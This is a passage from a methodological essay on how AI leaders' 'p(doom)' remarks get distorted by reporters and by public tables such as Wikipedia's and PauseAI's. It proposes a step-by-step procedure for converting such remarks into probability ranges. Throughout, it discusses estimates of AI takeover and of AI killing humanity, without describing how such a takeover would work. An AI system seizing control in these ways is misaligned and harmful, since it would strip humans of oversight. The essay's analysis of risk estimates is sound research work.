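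Constantin kept two conditional figures separate from the 10% estimate. Christiano put the risk at significantly more than 10% if developers race ahead without precautions, and he thought superintelligence had perhaps a one in three chance of arriving within a year if the industry does not slow down. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, kept the one in three and its condition in his summary, though in his title he wrote only that such AI could be 12 months away. Readers cannot divide 10% by one third to infer that Christiano gives takeover a 30% chance if superintelligence arrives, because the one third assumes no slowdown and the 10% apparently does not.

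His two November figures for the coming year, 10% and 20%, don't necessarily conflict either, because the 20% includes collateral damage as well as a completed takeover.

These remarks also give some idea of what Christiano means by "meaningful". In September, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If his view had not changed by November, "meaningful" could mean something like 10% a year. But it may have changed, because Constantin reports that he was impressed by the hundreds of mathematical results AI systems had produced in about a month.

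### Five types of error

Most of these changes belong to one of five types.

| Type of error | What the speaker said | What a later version said |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | Fridman: "about 10%" | Pichai estimates about 10% |
| Stronger event | Amodei: "really, really badly" | Human extinction |
| Changed deadline | Hubinger: "within the next decade" | By 2030 |
| Lost condition | Christiano: a coin flip on "the most rapid trajectory" | A coin flip at best |
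| Bound turned into a point | Hubinger: ">10%" | One in ten |

Naming the wrong speaker is the worst of these errors for anyone collecting estimates, because it records a number for someone who never gave one. A headline that identifies a speaker by job can cause a milder version of this error. Christiano told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen, but a reader who sees "OpenAI board member" may assume the board shares his estimate. Constantin's article corrects this impression directly under the headline.

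Replacing the event with a more severe one can greatly exaggerate a risk even if the number stays the same, as happened with Christiano's 50%. Reporting a bound as a point estimate usually distorts the remark less, and it can make the speaker sound less worried, because their actual estimate may be higher. Changing a deadline or dropping a condition can have a large or small effect, depending on beliefs the speaker may never have stated.

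Errors can also make the speaker sound less alarmed. Scribner's "non-zero" and Windows Central's "job losses" each softened the original remark. These cases don't show how often reporters get such remarks wrong, because only the altered versions attract attention.

Second-hand reporting probably explains some of the errors. Okemwa relied on Axios for Pichai's words, and the Forecasting Research Institute cited Axios for Amodei's. TechRadar based its 2023 article about Christiano on Business Insider's account, and The Daily Beast cited VentureBeat. A writer who never sees the original question is unlikely to notice a missing condition. But Shendruk had Hubinger's exact words and still changed the deadline, so seeing the original is not enough unless the writer also checks each part of the restatement against it.

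### The case for the reporters

Reporters took the idea of "doom" from the interviews, in which Fridman and VandeHei both asked for a p(doom). People normally understand an answer in the terms of the question. If someone asks a forecaster for the chance of rain tomorrow and hears "30%", it is fair to report a 30% chance of rain, even though the forecaster never mentioned rain. Pichai used the term "p(doom)" himself and did not object to Fridman's definition, so Okemwa had some reason to write about existential doom.

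This defense is weaker for Amodei, who did object to the term. But he did not say what he meant by "badly". VandeHei could have asked, for example, whether the 25% was for extinction. Journalists who wrote about the exchange later could only guess or leave the phrase unexplained.

Quoting a leader's vague phrase without explaining it is usually better, and it does not have to make a headline dull or long. Axios and TechRadar both put Amodei's exact words in their headlines. If there is room for another sentence, it is most useful to add the question he was asked. "Asked for his p(doom), Amodei said he hated the term and gave a 25% chance of things going 'really, really badly'" takes up two lines and shows readers that he never mentioned extinction.

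## How public tables of p(doom) values are compiled

A public list of p(doom) values puts dozens of remarks from AI leaders in a single column, so its compilers have to reduce each one to a few characters.

The best-known list is the table in Wikipedia's article on p(doom), which had 39 rows by November 2026. Each row gives a name, a probability, a few words about the person, a link to a source and usually a date. The table has no columns for the event, horizon or condition, so editors put them in footnotes or leave them out. Thirteen rows have a footnote about the estimate, and only four of those footnotes give a deadline for the catastrophe.

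PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, publishes a *List of p(doom) values*. The percentages link to their sources. In a note above the list, PauseAI warns that the figures are hard to compare because people define doom differently and often give no time horizon.

The research group AI Impacts uses the most careful format. Its *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, last updated in December 2023, has a column for exactly what each person was estimating and another for whether the figure is their latest. For example, it has three rows for Adam Gleave's estimates of the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm: 60–70% if nobody works on safety, 30–40% with a typical amount of safety work and 10–20% in the best case. The page also shows how some people reached their figures. Joseph Carlsmith's 5% is the product of six conditional probabilities, 0.65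 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95.

A table in this format can still contain mistakes. The probability column includes a 2019 figure of 10% from Paul Christiano, which is how much worse he expected the future to be because of a failure to align AI, not the probability of such a failure. A 20% chance of losing half the future's value would produce the same number. AI Impacts also marked it as his most recent known estimate seven months after he had published the fuller set that included 22% for an AI takeover.

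### Six entries and the words behind them

The table compares six of Wikipedia's entries with the remarks they came from.

| Person | Remark | Wikipedia's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out | <0.01% |
| Holden Karnofsky | Little sympathy for anyone under 10% or over 90% | 10–90% |
| Shane Legg | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | c. 5–50%, dated 2025 |
| Sam Altman | "Big enough to take seriously" | >0% |
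| Demis Hassabis | "Worth researching really carefully" | >0% |
| Grady Booch | As likely as all the oxygen in his room moving to a corner | c. 0% |

Wikipedia's table lists 0.01% for LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, but he may never have given that number. Wikipedia cites TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, which doesn't quote him. The words about an asteroid that Wikipedia's footnote puts in quotation marks are the reporter's. A month earlier, in March 2024, Thomas's *Are we ready for P(doom)?* in The Spectator gave the same figure and credited PauseAI for its numbers. PauseAI's entry for LeCun also includes the note "less likely than an asteroid", so the 0.01% probably began as someone's conversion of that comparison into a number.

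The "<0.01%" in LeCun's row is not a very good conversion of his comparison with an asteroid "wiping us out". An impact like the one that killed off the dinosaurs happens perhaps once in 100 million years, so the chance of one in a given century is 0.0001%, a hundred times smaller than the limit in his row. Asteroids about a kilometer across, which could kill a large part of humanity without wiping it out, arrive roughly once in 500,000 years. The chance of one in a given century is 0.02%, twice the limit. "Wiping us out" fits the larger asteroid better, in which case "<0.01%" is true but the limit is much higher than it needs to be.

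LeCun has since used a different comparison. In September 2026, Scribner reported that LeCun called any estimate a wild guess but thought doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who gives nuclear war on that scale a 1% chance this century could say the same and mean 0.1%, which is ten times Wikipedia's limit of 0.01%.

Karnofsky, a former head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was writing in August 2022 about a scenario in which developers build transformative AI very soon, and was describing other people's opinions that he considered overconfident. His own estimate presumably lay between the two limits, but it could have been 15% or 60%, and it applied only to that scenario. Readers can work this out from Wikipedia's footnote, which quotes the remark with its condition.

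The range is also better than the entry it replaced. *P(doom)*, a March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article, lists Karnofsky at 50% and cites Thomas, who took the figure from PauseAI. The 50% may be the midpoint of the range or come from another remark.

Jan Leike of Anthropic also has a 10–90% entry, and his is better supported. An interviewer gave "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent" as a personal guess, and Leike replied that he would probably give the same range. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes the exchange. It appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two researchers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone.

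Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave his answer in 2011. The date in Wikipedia's table, May 23, 2025, is the day an editor retrieved the page. Legg was speaking more than a decade before ChatGPT's release, but a reader of the table would naturally assume that he formed this view after seeing it. The interviewer had asked about human extinction "as a result of badly done AI", and Legg's 5% or 50% was for extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He also thought that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, so he might well have given a higher figure for a longer period.

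The ">0%" listed for Altman and Hassabis means only that the risk isn't zero, which hardly anyone disputes. It omits the informative part of their remarks, which was, in effect, that the risk was large enough to act on. Like "non-negligible", that has no fixed percentage, but printing the original wording in the cell would have been more accurate and taken up little more room.

Booch, a software engineer, was presumably joking, but taken literally, his comparison implies an extremely small probability. A small room contains about 10²⁶ oxygen molecules, and each spends about half its time in the left half of the room. The chance that all of them are there at a given moment is ½ to the power of 10²⁶, and the chance that they are all in one corner is smaller still. "About 0%" is therefore a fair conversion of his words, but listing it in a table presents his apparent ridicule of the question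 as an answer.

The March copy listed Roko Mijic, known for a thought experiment about a vengeful AI, at −60% to −50%. Mijic had written on X that his p(doom) was "negative 50%". A probability can't be negative, though he may have meant that AI makes catastrophe less likely overall. The row was gone by November.

### Geoffrey Hinton's two numbers

Wikipedia lists both figures from Hinton's METR session, more than 50% as an independent impression and 10–20% all things considered. In the session, he explained why he rarely gives the higher figure publicly: "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less."

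The lower figure is usually the one quoted. Axios gave only the 10–20% figure when the extinction debate took off in September 2026, but If Anyone Builds It quotes only the "more than 50 percent" and labels it his personal estimate. Someone who saw both figures without the labels would think he had changed his mind or contradicted himself.

PauseAI gives a third version in its entry for him, noting that he "recently said 'Kinda 50-50' on good outcomes for humanity" and had earlier mentioned 10%. PauseAI lists him just below a group of safety researchers whose average is 30%, according to Thomas, so the compilers may have averaged 10% and 50%. That would combine an estimate of extinction with an estimate of every outcome that isn't good.

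Reporters have also given the lower figure as the probability of several different events. The table compares TechRadar's article with The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024), Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, and accounts from TechSpot and Fortune.

| Account | Figure | Event | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechRadar | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | Within 20 years |
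| The Guardian | 10–20% | Human extinction | Within three decades |
| TechSpot | 10–20% | AI takes over | None |
| Fortune | 10–20% | AI wipes out humans | After superintelligence is developed |
| Digital Watch | 20% | Catastrophic outcomes | Within 20 years |

Some of this variation comes from Hinton himself. TechSpot quotes him directly on AI taking over, and he called the 10–20% figure "just a wild guess". He seems to use it as a general answer to questions about AI disaster, without recalculating it for each event.

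In October 2026, Hinton more or less confirmed this when he answered Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who had complained that Hinton's number was based on neither science nor research. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with The Guardian, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything and wanted to convey that something extremely serious could happen. He compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. That comparison would be misleading if he privately believed 0.1%, so a list-maker can still learn something about his beliefs from the number, but can't use it for fine comparisons with the rows above and below it.

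Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". A compiler could easily record this as another figure for Hinton. But like Karnofsky's remark, it describes which estimates he finds reasonable, and he could say it while believing the risk is 20%.

### Different questions in one column

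Geoffrey Irving, Emad Mostaque and Paul Christiano all have 50% in Wikipedia's table, but they were estimating different things. Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, assumed that someone creates superintelligence. Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, specified "an undefined time period" in the statement that *If Anyone Builds It* quotes. Christiano's figure covers irreversible damage to humanity's future within ten years of powerful AI.

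Sorting can even put people in the wrong order. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 1% chance of wiping out humanity in each year that humanity survives. The total risk is 1 − 0.99⁶⁹, or 50%, over 69 years and 9.6% over the next ten. That person could appear in the table at 50%, far above Evan Hubinger's ">10%", despite being slightly less worried than Hubinger about the coming decade.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. According to AI Impacts, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a 2% chance in 2023 that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. Wikipedia's 2026 entry for him is 5–50%, "depending on the definition of doom", and that range covers many ways in which humans might doom themselves with AI's involvement. He may have become much more worried or been answering a much broader question.

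Some definitions of doom include outcomes that most readers would not expect. One breakdown by the forecaster Peter Wildeford adds up to about 25%, including seven percentage points for futures in which AI systems broadly share human values but people still cause an existential catastrophe by abusing animals or digital minds.

Bounds and ranges create a further problem, because a sorted list needs one position for each row. Sorting Wikipedia's table by the printed numbers puts Altman's and Hassabis's ">0%" beside the investor Marc Andreessen's 0%, and below LeCun's "<0.01%". On PauseAI's list, Leike comes between Mostaque and Christiano, which suggests that the compilers ranked his 10–90% by its midpoint. Ranking by midpoint treats a range that wide the same as an estimate of 50%, even though the range expresses much more uncertainty.

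PauseAI's list of names also includes familiar dangers for comparison. Ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette appear just above Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whom Wikipedia lists at over 80%. That arithmetic is right, because a player who spins the cylinder of a six-shot revolver before each pull has a 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or 84%, chance of dying. The comparisons make the probabilities vivid, which helps a campaign. But the shark attack at the bottom of the list is a yearly risk, while many of the people above it gave no time period.

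Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* groups people by whether they think outside control of AI can work, rather than ranking them by number, and marks those who lead or co-founded companies that build frontier AI. This keeps some of the reasoning that a number leaves out. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a related criticism of p(doom): a high figure may come from someone who thinks the world can't prevent disaster or from someone who thinks it can but won't, and the two would probably support different policies.

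### Who gets a row

To appear in Wikipedia's table, a person needs to have made a remark that an editor can find and convert to a probability. Huang has no row, although he is among the most influential people in the industry and has made his opinion clear. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reports that he called AI doom predictions "hurtful". Sundar Pichai has no row either, and the 10% from his interview with Lex Fridman is correctly listed under Fridman's name. Lila Ibrahim is also missing, though her "not zero" would convert to ">0%" as easily as Hassabis's remark did.

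The table includes a live streamer and two technology journalists, but nobody from a Chinese AI company. Four of the 39 entries cite Doom Debates, a show about AI catastrophe. People who find the question of p(doom) silly are probably less likely to appear on it. Most AI researchers have never been famous enough for an interviewer to ask them for an estimate.

This selection may make the listed figures higher than those of the field as a whole. The median of Wikipedia's table is 20%, counting each range as its midpoint and each bound as its limit, using Hinton's lower figure, and leaving out the two ">0%" entries. The machine-learning researchers whom PauseAI lists as a group had medians of 5% to 10%, depending on the survey question. The comparison is rough because the table mixes different events and time horizons, which may explain some of the gap. The table also includes skeptics, such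 as LeCun, Booch and Andreessen, but its median is still not a reliable guide to the typical view of AI experts.

### Copies without the footnotes

When Hubinger's post spread in September 2026, writers went to the lists for background. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), in his blog post *P(doom)*, linked to the Wikipedia article and reported Dario Amodei's "apparent probability of something bad happening" as 10–25%. That vague description is quite close to what Amodei said. The range is less accurate, because Wikipedia dates it to the September 2025 interview in which he said 25%, and the 10–25% came from an earlier remark.

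Four days later Shendruk printed a table of five people with no notes on what each had meant. All five figures match the March copy of Wikipedia's table. Shendruk had just defined p(doom) as the probability of human extinction, so readers would take every row, including Amodei's, as an estimate of that. Altman's row was ">0%", without the footnote in which he calls the risk big enough to take seriously.

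Elon Musk's row was 10–30%, as in March. By November, Wikipedia's editors had changed it to 10–20%, which matches his estimate of "about 10% or 20% or something like that," as quoted by TechRadar.

The editors made a larger correction for Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. In March his entry was 50%, with a footnote explaining that he saw a 50% chance of AI reaching human-level capabilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that it would then turn against humanity, either by itself or under human direction. In the same 2023 interview, he put the chance of catastrophe at around 20%. An editor had apparently mistaken one of the inputs for his final estimate. The entry now gives 20%, but anyone who copied the table in the spring has the 50% figure.

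Wikipedia keeps every old version of its pages, so a writer who uses the table can link to the exact version. It is even better to follow the row's link to the interview or article it cites, which would have caught the error about Bengio.

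## A procedure for converting a statement into a probability range

Compilers of public tables usually go from a remark to a percentage in one jump. Working in smaller steps doesn't remove the guesswork, but it lets other people see each guess and replace it. A careful compiler first decides which probability the list is meant to hold, such as the chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050, and then does the following for each remark:

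1. Find the recording or the original text.
2. Copy out the question and the full answer.
3. Fill in the five parts of a usable probability, writing "missing" wherever the speaker gave nothing.
4. Turn the phrase or number into a range.
5. Adjust the range to the list's event, horizon and condition.
6. Have a second person code the remark without seeing the speaker's name or the first person's answers, and measure how well the two agree.
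7. Publish the range with the quotation and every assumption.

### From the recording to a first range

Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quotes Hinton in the headline as seeing "a 1% chance" that AI will destroy us. His usual figure is 10% to 20%, and he once said that the probability of an AI takeover was very likely more than 1%. He may have made a large change to his estimate, or he may have been answering a narrower question or one with a short deadline. His words may also have been translated into Spanish and back, because the article appeared in the English edition of El País, a Spanish newspaper. A compiler needs the full answer, and preferably the recording, before entering any figure.

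An essay is easier to work from because the author chose every word. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and now holds the same post at Resolution, a new organization that works on aligning superintelligence. His statement fills in like this:

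| Part | What the essay supplies |
|---|---|
| Event definition | Everyone dies because of the development of smarter-than-human AI |
| Horizon | Missing for the deaths, though he thinks actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome |
| Condition | Missing |
| Number or range | About 50%, with no claim to precision |
| Independent impression or all-things-considered estimate | Missing |

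The horizon has to stay blank until the compiler makes an explicit assumption about it, because "two to ten years" may not be the deadline. People could make the fatal decisions in 2030 and die in 2045.

For the first range, the best evidence is a number that the same speaker has attached to the same phrase. If there isn't one, the compiler can use the middle 80% of survey answers, which is 15% to 60% for "could happen". If the speaker gives only a bound, the range should run from there to the end of the scale, so "more than 10%" becomes 10% to 100%. A compiler might lower the top by arguing that someone who believed 60% would have said "more than half", but should then publish that assumption too. Round figures should also become ranges. Irving explained that his 50% reflects several unresolved fundamental debates, so 35% to 65% is probably a fairer entry than 50%.

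### Changing the horizon

Suppose a speaker gives a probability p₁ for an event within T₁ years, and the list needs the probability p₂ for T₂ years. If the risk is the same every year, humanity has the same chance, s, of getting through each one. The chance of getting through T₁ years is s multiplied by itself T₁ times, and this must equal 1 − p₁. So s = (1 − p₁)^(1/T₁), and over T₂ years

p₂ = 1 − (1 − p₁)^(T₂/T₁)

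In September 2026 Evan Hubinger gave a probability of more than 10% for the next ten years. If we take it as exactly 10% and assume the risk is the same each year, the yearly risk is about 1.05%. The risk by the end of 2030, 4.3 years later, is 1 − 0.9^0.43, or 4.4%. The risk by the end of 2100, 74 years later, is 1 − 0.9^7.4, or 54%. Multiplying the 10% by 7.4 instead would give 74% for 2100, and the same method would turn an initial figure of 20% into an impossible 148%.

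The difference between 4.4% and 10% matters to anyone planning for 2030. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether it was still worth investing in a pension, and put the odds of humans existing in 2030 at almost 90%. If the 10% came from Hubinger's post and the risk is constant over time, those odds would be better than 95%.

However, constant risk is a doubtful assumption for AI. The formula suits dangers such as asteroid impacts, which are about equally likely every year, whereas the danger from AI depends on what the systems can do. The radio station Gaydio reported that Hubinger called the risk from present models "low" but was worried about superintelligence, which suggests a risk that starts low and rises. He also thought that AI was being used to build smarter AI sooner than expected, so the rise could come early. Irving's two to ten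 years suggest a critical period, after which the risk might fall because humanity has either solved the problem or lost control. The table applies three risk patterns to the same 10% over ten years.

| Pattern of risk | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| The same every year | 4.4% | 54% |
| Rises steadily from zero for ten years, then drops to 0.1% a year | 1.9% | 16% |
| All of it comes before 2031, with none afterwards | 10% | 10% |

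A speaker who expects the yearly risk to be constant may still be unsure how large it is, and this uncertainty also lowers the long-range figure. Suppose a speaker thinks AI is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 20% risk of extinction every decade. The speaker would give 10% for the first decade, as before. By 2100 the dangerous kind of AI would have an 81% chance of killing everyone and the harmless kind none, so the speaker's figure would be about 40%, well below the formula's 54%. The figure is lower because each decade of survival would be evidence that AI is the harmless kind.

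Without an assumption about how risk changes over time, a compiler knows only that the probability cannot fall as the period gets longer. Hubinger's estimate, read as exactly 10%, therefore implies at most 10% by 2030 and at least 10% by 2100. A careful entry would give these limits and perhaps the constant-risk figure within each.

### Adding or removing a condition

The overall risk implied by a conditional estimate is the sum of two parts. The first is the conditional probability times the probability that the condition comes true, and the second is the risk if it doesn't come true times the probability that it doesn't. The best-known public table lists Irving's 50% as conditional on someone creating superintelligence. If that has a 60% chance, the first part is 0.50 × 0.60 = 30%. If AI would still have a 2% chance of killing everyone without superintelligence, the second part is 0.02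 × 0.40 = 0.8%, for a total of 30.8%.

The multiplication is right only if the 50% is conditional on superintelligence being built, and the essay in TIME doesn't word it that way. If Irving meant 50% overall, he has already allowed for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence, and multiplying by 60% would count it twice. A 50% overall risk and a 60% chance of superintelligence would imply that superintelligence, once built, had roughly an 83% chance of killing everyone (0.50/0.60).

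For Irving, the two readings may give almost the same probability. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he accepted the host's summary of his view, that superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years, but added that it could take longer. We can't tell from the most likely date how probable he thinks it is that superintelligence arrives at all. But if he puts that at 95%, his overall figure is about 48%, which rounds to 50%.

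The 60% therefore probably isn't Irving's. Multiplying his 50% by another forecaster's 60% gives 30%, which is the probability for a reader who trusts Irving about the danger and the other forecaster about the timing. That can be useful, but the 30% should not go in a table under Irving's name.

Irving's estimate may also depend on when superintelligence arrives. He told 80,000 Hours that he would much prefer to have more time to work out how to make such systems safe, so he would presumably give a lower risk for an arrival in 2045 than for one in 2029. If much of the forecaster's 60% comes from late arrivals, applying Irving's 50% to all of it overstates the risk.

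### Moving from one event to another

Extinction is one kind of catastrophe, so the probability of extinction equals the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the share of catastrophes that end in extinction. A compiler can estimate this share from forecasters who gave probabilities for both. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the median superforecaster (a generalist with a proven record on short-range questions) gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. The share is therefore 0.38/2.13, or about 0.18.

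Suppose a leader gives a 25% chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2100. Using the superforecasters' ratio of extinction to catastrophe, 0.18, the chance of extinction is 25% × 0.18 = 4.5%. But the same superforecasters gave 0.01% for catastrophe and 0.0001% for extinction by 2030, a ratio of 0.01, which would lower the leader's chance of extinction to 0.25%. If the leader thinks half of such catastrophes would kill everyone, it is 12.5%. The same 25% can therefore produce extinction estimates that differ by a factor of 50.

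The ratio depends on how people think an AI catastrophe would unfold. Some forecasters in the tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and AI would have little reason to spend the resources needed to reach them. But someone who expects a superintelligence to remake the planet for its own purposes would put the ratio close to 1. Applying the superforecasters' ratio to that person's statement would replace the belief that makes them worried with its opposite.

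Converting from extinction to catastrophe makes it obvious when a borrowed ratio doesn't fit the speaker. Dividing Hubinger's 10% for extinction by 0.18 gives a 56% chance of catastrophe, which he might or might not accept, but dividing it by 0.01 gives an impossible 1,000%. Using group medians adds a smaller error, because the forecaster with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. The speaker's own ratio is much better if one exists. For vague events such as things going "really, really badly", there is no measured ratio to borrow.

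### "A high risk" carried through every step

In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Suppose the compiler of a list needs the probability that an AI takeover kills at least 10% of humanity within ten years, whatever governments and companies do. Christiano also gave numbers that month, so his phrase is a good test of the procedure. The compiler can convert it without using those numbers, then compare the result with them.

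The remark has a three-year horizon and a defined event, a takeover, which he defined in the same lectures. It has no stated condition, and he didn't say whether it was an independent impression or an all-things-considered estimate. "High risk" could mean anything above 1%, as it does on the 1996 medical scale, or as much as 50%, the highest probability that students and doctors took the label to mean.

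His estimate may be conditional on nobody slowing AI development, because elsewhere in the lectures he tied his "coin flip" to the fastest path. The low end in the table assumes that it is, that there is a 40% chance of no slowdown, and that a slowdown would eliminate the risk. For the event, his 2023 estimates were a 22% chance of a takeover and an 11% chance of one that kills most people. By those figures, at least half of takeovers, and perhaps all, would kill 10% of humanity or more.

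| Step | Assumption at the low end | Assumption at the high end | Range so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Just above 1% counts as high | High means 50% | 1–50% |
| Condition | Applies only without a slowdown | Applies in any case | 0.4–50% |
| Horizon | No further risk after three years | The same risk every year | 0.4–90% |
| Event | Half of takeovers kill 10% of humanity | All do | 0.2–90% |

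The top of the final range is 450 times the bottom. This range is wider than anyone's real uncertainty about his view, because each end combines the most extreme assumption at every step, and those assumptions are unlikely to all be right. A compiler could instead give each assumption a probability, draw thousands of random combinations and report the middle 80% of the results. The range would be narrower, but its width would depend on probabilities the compiler had invented.

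Christiano's own number narrows the range far more. Later that month he said that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", apparently without assuming that nobody slows down. If we take this as 10%, the ten-year risk of takeover is between 10%, if all the danger falls in the first year, and 65%, if every year is as dangerous as the first. Allowing for the share of takeovers that kill 10% of humanity widens the range to 5% to 65%. The top is now 13 times the bottom, and most of that gap comes from converting a one-year risk into a ten-year risk. Asking him about the next ten years instead of one would have removed that part of the uncertainty.

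A compiler could also use his number to estimate what he means by "high risk". At 10% a year, the chance of takeover within three years is 27%, and the compiler could apply that figure the next time he calls something a high risk.

The published entry might read, "The probability that an AI takeover kills at least 10% of humanity by November 2036 is between 5% and 65%. This range is based on his estimate of about a 10% chance of a takeover within a year, and assumes that the yearly risk never rises and that at least half of takeovers would be this deadly." A reader who thinks the risk will rise can see which assumption to change.

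### Bengio's 20% and the reasoning behind it

Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of around 20% is easier to convert because he also gave some of his inputs. He put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at 50%, and the chance that it would then turn against humanity, either on its own or because people used it that way, at more than 50%.

Someone who saw only the 20% would not know whether it covered a decade or a century. If it covered a century at constant risk, the risk in the first decade would be only about 2%, so the range for that decade would be 2% to 20%. The inputs rule out most of that range because they tie the estimate to AI that arrives by about 2033, although the catastrophe itself could come somewhat later.

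Multiplying his two figures, 50% and more than 50%, gives more than 25%, not the 20% he stated. He may have rounded down, or he may have thought that at most about four in five large-scale attacks on humanity would succeed. Either way, a range of 20% to 25% or slightly more fits everything he said.

A reader can also update Bengio's estimate. His figures imply a risk of about 40% if human-level AI arrives within the decade (20%/50%). Someone who accepts that 40% but now thinks arrival by 2033 is 90% likely would get 36% (90% × 40%). Like the 30% calculated from Irving's estimate, this is the reader's estimate, not Bengio's.

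In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio suggests estimating the probabilities of better-defined events whose sequence could lead to catastrophe. He offers experts a poll of four statements, the first of which begins with an assumption about regulation. The probabilities can be multiplied together only if each one assumes that the earlier events have happened. Long chains can also mislead, because people tend to give a middling probability to a step they are unsure about. Six steps at 70% each multiply to about 12%, even if the speaker considers each step likely.

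### What happened when researchers coded AI timelines

Researchers have tried to convert many loose public remarks about AI into comparable figures, though these were dates, not probabilities. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to collect 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed the 95 about when AI would match human abilities.

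Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If a prediction concerned AI somewhat below or above human level, he used its date unchanged, because the two kinds were about equally common. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required judgment, because they could describe either a range or an end date.

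A reader of *AI timeline predictions*, a LessWrong post about the analysis, worried that using the median expert threw away valuable information. A survey in which half the experts say 10 years and half say 100 would look much like one in which everybody says 55. A p(doom) list loses information in the same way when it replaces "10–90%" with 50%.

In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong published the dataset both with and without the dates he had coded. He encouraged others to code the version without them, to fix their rules in advance, and to publish their results whether or not they agreed with his. He also noted that the data included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer believed. Even a correctly coded estimate may not reflect the speaker's current opinion if the remark is old.

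AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a second attempt, with different rules. AI Impacts recorded up to two dates for each person. The first is the latest year by which the person's statement implied that AI was less likely than not to have arrived. The second is the earliest year by which it implied that AI was more likely than not to have arrived. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives 2080 for the first date and nothing for the second. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both.

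AI Impacts thought the midpoint rule could give different dates to people who probably agreed. Someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" gets a date 100 years away, while someone who expects it "within about 100 years" can get one only 50 years away. But AI Impacts' own rules have a similar weakness. They record 3000 for a person who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, and 2060 for a person who expects AI by 2020 but is asked only about 2060. The recorded date is a limit that depends on the question, much like ">0%" for a leader who was never asked for a more exact figure.

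The choice of rule changed the median date by only a few years. Armstrong's median was 2030, and it stayed there after AI Impacts cut the list from 95 entries to 65 by removing duplicates, survey summaries and other unsuitable entries. The two-date rules gave medians of 2033 and 2037. This is somewhat reassuring for the median of a long list, but the choice of rule could still change the date for a single entry by 50 years.

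A more serious mistake concerned who counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached a prediction, in which one of the labels was "expert authority". Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

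Armstrong then compared four groups that AI Impacts had defined. Among researchers working specifically on general AI, 54% of predictions put its arrival 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The groups were small, but they no longer looked alike. Grace could find the mistake only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data, and even so it took four years.

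### Checking the work with a second coder

Armstrong coded the dates alone, so nobody knows how often another careful reader would have chosen differently. A second coder, who could be a language model, can show this, provided both coders write down the rules first and the second sees only the question and answer. Hiding the speaker's name matters because a coder who knows a remark came from a famous pessimist may read more danger into it. If the wording reveals the speaker, Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether the prediction would seem more or less convincing coming from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber.

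For yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a remark includes a horizon, the simplest measure is the share on which the coders agree. That share can be high by chance if most remarks get the same answer. Suppose two coders read 40 remarks, each marks the horizon as missing in 30, and they agree on 34, or 85%. If each had chosen their 30 at random, they would agree on 62.5% on average (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which here gives (85 − 62.5)/(100 − 62.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

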